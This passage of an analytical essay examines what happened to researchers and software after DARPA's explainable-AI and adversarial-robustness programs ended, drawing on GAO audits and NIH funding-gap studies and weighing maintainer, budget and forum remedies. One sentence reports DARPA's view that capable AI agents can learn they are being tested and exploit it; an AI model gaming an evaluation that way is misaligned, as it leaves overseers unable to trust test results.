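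The effects of GARD's end are harder to separate from those of other causes, because the program ended during the boom in language models. HigherGov's *HR00112020003*, *HR00112020007* and *HR00112020009* record DARPA's agreements with the Toyota institute, Maryland and Southern California. Each agreement was initially for about a year or less, but DARPA kept extending them, and all three expired between February and May 2024. If their expiry had driven researchers out of the subject, one would expect a burst of changes that spring.

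Maryland's change came earlier. Goldstein's team had six professors and a project called "Repelling Evasion and Poisoning Attacks", according to the University of Maryland's *Associate Perotto Professor Tom Goldstein receives $3.2 M DARPA Award*. Two of the six, Goldstein and the cryptographer Jonathan Katz, co-wrote the watermarking paper of January 2023 with others, sixteen months before their GARD agreement ended. Researchers in the field wanted to work on the new models, and they could do so while funded by GARD.

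The end date had a narrower effect. It forced teams without other money to find a new sponsor, which usually wanted something slightly different. The CDAO wanted tools for testers, so Kitware wrote them. UT Dallas needed a project that fitted a program on task guidance. Researchers can keep their data, colleagues and most of their methods through such a change and still stop studying their original question. Measuring the effect properly would require comparing XAI's and GARD's researchers with similar people whose grants continued through the same years, and counting how many in each group left or changed subject.

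### The program managers

Gunning created XAI during his third tour as a DARPA program manager. He left at the program's midpoint in 2019 and had retired by the time it ended. Turek had joined the agency in July 2018, so the two overlapped for at least several months before Turek took over. Turek was at DARPA for all of GARD, and by March 2024, when that program was winding down, he was deputy director of the office that had run both programs. He had also managed Reverse Engineering of Deceptions, a smaller effort with the same aim as Feizi's project on tracing attacks.

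People moved in both directions between DARPA and its contractors. Turek had led a computer vision team at Kitware, and Gunning had worked at PARC between tours at DARPA. Kitware had joined Berkeley's team before Turek went to DARPA, so he did not bring the company into XAI. Managers with such backgrounds know which contractors can deliver working software, but they may also judge old colleagues' results generously.

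After leading XAI's Rutgers team, Shafto became a DARPA program manager and took charge of AIQ. That program works on mathematical guarantees and comes closest to the theory GARD never produced. AIQ has no documented link to XAI's budget or software.

GARD's management was less stable. Siegelmann, Draper and Velasquez each represented it at some point. Most managers have another career to go back to, and the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6* introduces Draper as both a DARPA manager and a professor at Colorado State University. Velasquez also managed TIAMAT, a program on transferring what autonomous systems learn in simulations to the real world. By 2024 Goldstein's group was crediting TIAMAT in papers on language models. A manager who moves to a new program can bring along a familiar team, but the team will work on the new program's problem.

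Some continuity came from people other than program managers. Jennifer Wang, who worked for a consulting firm, gave DARPA technical support on both XAI and GARD. Vorm, who had led XAI's evaluation, was deputy director of the Naval Research Laboratory's center for autonomous systems in 2021. A government laboratory outlasts individual programs, so it is a sensible place to keep knowledge about testing explanations on people. AI Forge's rules later excluded the laboratory from its projects.

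The agency retained people and contractors better than it retained methods. XAI's managers had concluded that careful user studies were essential to judging an explanation, but AI Forge's interpretability challenges did not call for comparisons of users with and without explanations.

### People with little or no public record

Professors and company leads are easy to follow because they have web pages, grants and titles. Students did much of the research, and they would have left anyway when they finished their degrees. Omar Montasser, for example, was a doctoral student of Srebro's at the Toyota institute. He co-wrote *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020), which credits the agreement number of the institute's GARD award. His thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, appeared in June 2023, eight months before that award ran out,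 so his graduation explains his departure better than the end of GARD does. He later joined the faculty at Yale, and a table that lists only his adviser would miss someone who took the subject to another university.

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) lists support for Yogesh Balaji and Goldstein from GARD, three other DARPA sources, the Air Force and the National Science Foundation. By 2022 Balaji was at the chip company Nvidia, working on a model that generates pictures from text. His training in robustness may have been useful there, but a sponsor couldn't tell that from his job title.

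Both men can be traced because they kept publishing. Funding notes sometimes name students. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), for example, names Jiefeng Chen and Jihye Choi, who shared GARD support with Jha. But a student who left for a bank or a hospital and never published again would disappear from these records, as would the staff who recruited and guided the participants in XAI's user studies.

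Classified and commercial work is just as hard to trace. An engineer from Raytheon or Charles River could have spent the years since 2021 building explanation tools for an intelligence agency without publishing a paper, releasing code or naming the sponsor. Several of the dashes in the table are for companies like these, which may have continued more of their work than the universities, whose researchers have to publish to keep their jobs.

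## What studies of fixed-term research funding add

Many of XAI's and GARD's researchers changed subject, employer or sponsor around the time their programs ended. The end dates may have caused some of these changes, but two cases are too few to tell how many, and there is no similar program without an end date to compare them with.

### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of XAI's end date would require knowing what its twelve teams would have done with another four years of money, while the effect of the program itself depends on what they would have done with no DARPA money at all. XAI might have sped up research considerably, and its closure might still have mattered little because the researchers already had other grants.

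Comparing XAI with GARD doesn't help much, because XAI closed before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GARD closed after. The programs also had different subjects and contractors, and only GARD had a Pentagon office waiting for its tools. Losing bidders would make a better comparison group, since a team that narrowly missed a contract probably resembled one that narrowly won, but DARPA does not normally publish losing bids.

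In the same years, company hiring and the arrival of language models also drew researchers away, whether or not their grants were running out.

Company hiring could make the end of a program look more harmful than it was, but regulation probably had the opposite effect. It gave companies a reason to pay for explanations and robustness tests, which could hide some of the harm. The EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, a year after XAI began, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind some automated decisions. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions and requires developers of high-risk systems to guard against data poisoning and adversarial examples.

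*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) helps separate some of these causes by comparing US-based scientists affected by US-China tensions with a control group. The affected scientists won less federal funding and moved further from their usual topics. They were also more likely to switch topics before receiving any new grant, so new sponsors' wishes can't fully explain the shift. Goldstein's move to watermarking during GARD fits this pattern.

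### DARPA's record across many programs

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the 150 programs that DARPA successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 through 2014 (*Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, 2015). GAO could not reliably determine how many had transitioned because DARPA defined and recorded transitions inconsistently.

Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) reported that DARPA counted one disputed program, which aimed to keep algae and barnacles off ships, as a transition because the work had gone on to further development. GAO counted it as a failure because the funding had ended. GAO's reading is closer to the stricter test of continuation, which also depends on funding.

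The auditors then studied a random sample of ten programs and identified four factors behind successful transitions:

- military or commercial demand for the technology
- a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest
- collaboration with the organizations that might take over the results
- achievement of clearly defined technical goals.

GAO considered demand and lasting interest the most important factors, and both were generally visible when a program started. That makes them useful for planning, although GAO studied only ten programs, all of which DARPA had completed successfully.

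GARD fits GAO's list of factors better than XAI does. It had numerical targets from the start and the CDAO as a partner by its last year. Yet Kitware kept updating its XAI package long after releases of the successor to GARD's Armory had stopped. GAO's factors may be better at predicting whether another office accepts a tool than whether anyone maintains it.

GAO recommended that DARPA regularly review its programs' transition plans, give managers more training in transition and publish more technical data on completed programs. The Pentagon objected that DARPA's director already discussed transition at program reviews and that training tailored to each program worked better. In June 2018, when XAI was a year old, DARPA told GAO it planned no further action, and GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

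The records of DARPA and other Pentagon programs contain little about what happens to a technology after it is handed over. In a 2013 review, GAO found that programs meant to move technology into military use reported an average success rate of over 70 percent. About a quarter of the projects had gone to organizations such as test centers for further development, as XAI's and GARD's tools later did. Most of the programs did not track a technology after handing it over, so they could count a tool as a success even if nobody used it again.

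*Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, 2001), an older study that DARPA paid for, followed programs for longer. It traced 18 programs that began in fiscal 1991 for about a decade. Twelve of them, or 67 percent, had put products into military systems or into major systems still in development. The researchers expected 18 to 25 percent, based on industry data on new products.

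Half of the 18 were unusually easy to transition, because they were consortia that shared costs with industry or programs set up to insert a technology into a system. Seven of those nine succeeded, compared with five of the other nine. The researchers also suspected that they found so many successes because they searched so hard. Their earlier list of DARPA transitions in the 1990s had included only half of the products they later found from the 1991 programs. A search of public records for XAI and GARD could easily miss as large a share, particularly inside companies and classified programs.

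The Potomac Institute found that high turnover among program managers made transition harder. DARPA also had few ways to keep promoting a result after its program ended, especially if the manager had left. This is evidence that the end of a program can interfere with a handover, but the researchers had no similar programs that continued to compare against, so they could not measure how much damage it does.

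### When research money arrives late

Biomedical research offers better comparisons. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of the field, awards a standard grant called the R01, usually for four or five years. Laboratories can apply to renew it, but the money for a successful renewal sometimes arrives late. Researchers can compare laboratories whose money came late with similar ones whose money came on time. Because both groups won renewals, this avoids comparing good projects with rejected ones.

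The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change that would probably have happened anyway:

*Effect of a delay* = (*after* − *before*, delayed laboratories) − (*after* − *before*, other laboratories)

*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) examines spending records from 31 universities and defines a funding delay as a gap of more than 30 days between the old funding and the new. Among laboratories with a delay, those with only one R01 spent 52 percent less than the comparison group over 16 months, and 96 percent less in the worst month. Their spending caught up about nine months after the old grant expired. Spending stayed stable in laboratories with several R01s.

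Tham's estimates were too imprecise to show whether the delays reduced the number of publications. A count of papers might therefore miss a serious disruption, which is a reason not to rely on XAI's and GARD's publication records alone.

Staff suffered more lasting effects. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) linked laboratory staff to US tax and census records. After a funding delay, people in single-grant laboratories were 3 percentage points more likely to have no US job than staff with continuous funding, an increase of almost 40 percent. These figures imply that the share without a US job rose by about 11 points among staff who faced a delay and about 8 points among those who didn't. The difference lasted at least five years.

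About half of the people who lost US employment because of a delay appeared to have left the country. Employment fell most among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, by 6.1 percentage points, while the team found no effect on faculty employment. Among people who stayed and worked in the United States, earnings fell by 20 percent relative to colleagues with continuous funding. Delays of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. One laboratory head told the team about a technician who had already taken another job by the time the money came.

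These results can't be applied directly to DARPA's programs. The loss could be greater there, because a closed program never resumes, while an NIH delay ends when the money arrives. But XAI's and GARD's researchers knew years ahead roughly when their programs would end and could look for other work in time. Some GARD teams had less certainty than the program's schedule suggests, because they depended on repeated extensions of short agreements.

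Sudden funding losses differ from the planned end of a program. A professor quoted in *Existential dread* (2026), a study of physicists' views on changes in federal science funding, worried about "sustaining momentum" after delays and cancellations. Such evidence supports predictable funding, and a fixed-term program that runs its full course is fairly predictable.

The finding about researchers with several grants probably applies best to DARPA's programs. GARD's end should have disrupted researchers with other funders, such as Feizi and Goldstein, less than a team that depended on one contract. The effect on earnings probably applies least, because companies were competing for people with AI training. A company like Raytheon can also move an engineer to another contract, which a university laboratory with a single grant can't do.

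### Longer grants

Long-term funding might also change the kind of research people attempt. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two groups of biomedical scientists with similar early achievements. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, supported one group for long terms, tolerated early failure and let the scientists change their plans. The other group depended on NIH grants, with shorter review cycles and less tolerance of failure.

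The HHMI scientists published an estimated 39 percent more papers overall and 96 percent more papers among the most-cited one percent. They also published more papers that attracted little notice, as would be expected if they were taking more risks.

But HHMI's grants were also larger and had fewer conditions, so the extra time may not have caused the difference. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham tried to separate the effects of time and money by surveying professors at 150 leading American research universities. They presented each professor with a hypothetical grant of random size and length and asked how it would change their research.

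Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not those without tenure. Making a grant 15 to 30 percent longer or larger changed the chance that a professor would choose any given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. By that estimate, a fifth year of XAI would hardly have changed what its professors chose to work on.

Myers and Tham also estimated how much money professors would give up for more time. They assumed that the value of a grant of amount *A* and duration *D* is

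*v* = *α* · *A*^*γ* · *D*^(1 − *γ*)

where *α* is a constant for each researcher and *γ* is the weight on money, which they estimated at about 0.8. The price a professor would pay for one more year is then roughly

((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) · (*A* / *D*) = 0.25 · (*A* / *D*)

or a quarter of a year's funding. Someone with $1 million over five years would give up about $50,000. The answers concern imaginary grants, and they show what professors want, which may differ from what a sponsor needs.

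Two of these results suggest that longer programs may not solve the problem for AI assurance. Professors offered longer or larger grants were no more likely to put extra effort into accuracy or reliability, which is the closest thing in the survey to maintaining and rechecking a tool. The HHMI scientists were also more likely than the others to change the direction of their research. Long funding with few conditions may produce better science but make a team less likely to stay with its original question.

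XAI and GARD were also not especially short. The median grant at the surveyed universities was $300,000 for three years, while XAI's teams had about four years and far more money. Researchers in both programs had enough time for a substantial project, but no assured way to continue once it was finished.

Longer guarantees could still reduce the time researchers spend raising money. In the economic model in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), more guaranteed funding has this effect and increases total research time by about 25 percent. This prediction covers academic science as a whole, where many researchers write applications every year, but DARPA's performers had to win a place only about once every four years.

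### The case for end dates

An end date frees money and attention for new work. *The DARPA Model*, a history of the agency, says DARPA has relied on this since its early years. When its space programs moved to NASA, about half the staff left with them or returned to the military services. The agency later had to hand DEFENDER, its large missile defense program, to the Army, over the objections of some of its own managers. If DARPA had kept both, it would have had less room to explore new technologies.

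Maintaining any one software tool costs far less than the research behind it. Kitware's award of $2.2 million for two products was about an eighth of XAI's budget for fiscal 2019. But maintaining a tool from every program would cost so much that someone would have to decide which ones to drop. With 250 programs lasting about four years each, roughly 60 end every year. If each left behind one tool that cost $1 million a year to maintain, DARPA would be paying $600 million a year after a decade, about a fifth of its fiscal 2015 budget of $2.9 billion.

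End dates also stop weak research without requiring anyone to admit failure, but they stop strong research too, and there are other ways to stop weak work. In 2011 a hypersonic test vehicle exploded nine minutes into a planned thirty-minute flight, and DARPA ended the program that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018). The failed test was a better reason to stop than a date chosen years earlier. The NIH stops most projects by making them compete for renewal, and only about 20 percent of renewal applications succeed in a given year. However, good projects can lose staff while they wait for a decision.

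The argument about delivery is more persuasive. Without a deadline, a team can keep improving a prototype indefinitely. XAI's toolkit and GARD's handover to the CDAO both came near the end, when the managers had to decide what to leave behind. Of the twelve successful programs from 1991, eleven had at least demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions by the time they left DARPA. But some of the agency's customers complained to the Potomac Institute's researchers that DARPA stopped before a technology was ready for use. A deadline makes a team deliver something, but it may be a demonstration that nobody can use without more money.

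### Why assurance needs upkeep

Software for testing AI goes out of date after a program ends, unlike measurements from a test flight, which remain valid. A tool that attacks image classifiers must be updated as programming libraries change, and it needs new attacks as developers build new defenses. Testers who keep using an old version may approve a system that a newer attack would break. The tool can also become a security risk itself, as ART did in 2026.

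DARPA's plans for AI Forge support this argument. DARPA wrote in June 2026 that results on current static benchmarks do not credibly predict how an AI agent will perform in the real world, partly because capable agents can learn that they are being tested and exploit it. By October, the forum's website, which GovSignals runs, listed a second set of nine challenges in place of the original fifteen. The new set added AI assurance as a fourth subject, including a challenge on keeping the case for trusting a system defensible over time. A four-year program can develop ways to do this, but it will have ended before any rechecking in year six.

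Supporters of end dates can answer that upkeep isn't research, so DARPA is the wrong organization to pay for it. They can add that a method like RISE can outlast its original code, and that nobody needs to maintain a test for a model no longer in use.

This reply is right about DARPA, but whoever takes over still faces the problem. The military keeps equipment for decades, so a detector from 2022 may need testing long after researchers have lost interest in its design. DARPA therefore doesn't need to run longer programs, as long as another organization with enough money accepts responsibility for upkeep before the program closes.

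### A maintainer, a budget or a forum

The cheapest remedy would be for DARPA to require each team, before a program ends, to name the person or organization that will publish releases and fix security flaws. The Potomac Institute found that transitions depended heavily on individual champions at DARPA, in industry and in the military services, and recommended matching a manager's time at the agency to the length of the program. GAO reviewed a separate Pentagon program for rapid innovation, in which half of 44 completed projects transitioned. It found that commitment from the intended user and mature technology made success more likely.

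But naming a maintainer in a document does little if the maintainer's employer has other priorities. ART had a well-known maintainer in IBM, yet its security flaws did not lead to a prompt new release.

A maintenance budget pays someone to do the work, and it fits the software evidence better, since the tools with the newest releases had CDAO funding. The budget should depend on results, because Two Six stopped publishing releases despite having the same sponsor. A contract could require a working release every six months and a fix within a set number of days after someone reports a serious flaw.

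Finding money for maintenance is harder. Five percent of XAI's roughly $70 million would be $3.5 million, enough for about a year and a half at the rate of Kitware's 2024 award. DARPA can't save this sum for later, because Congress generally gives research money to the Pentagon for only two years at a time. Another office would have to request the maintenance budget every year, and might cut the work when its priorities changed.

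A standing forum addresses the research questions rather than the tools. DARPA hopes that AI Forge will build a "durable research ecosystem", and regularly revising the challenges should help it keep up with new models. The Potomac Institute had suggested that DARPA sometimes continue promoting a good technology after its program ended, in case the market was not ready at first. A forum that outlives its projects could do this because it would still have staff when a user appeared.

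However, AI Forge's twelve-month projects could make life less stable for researchers. With calls about every six months, a team that loses one round would wait at least half a year for another chance, and the NIH studies found damage after gaps of little more than a month. Professors with several grants could probably manage such a gap, but a student or programmer whose whole salary came from one project might leave. Even a successful forum would need a separate budget to maintain the software its projects leave behind.

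For tools, the best choice is a named maintainer whose budget depends on releases and repairs. A forum is better for questions that change with the technology, as long as good teams can apply for their next project before the current one ends.

DARPA could also use the maintenance budget to create the comparison that XAI and GARD lack. If more finished tools qualified than the budget could cover, the agency could choose among them by lottery. Three years later, it could compare the funded and unfunded tools by how many still ran on current models, how quickly their security flaws were fixed, and how many test offices used them.
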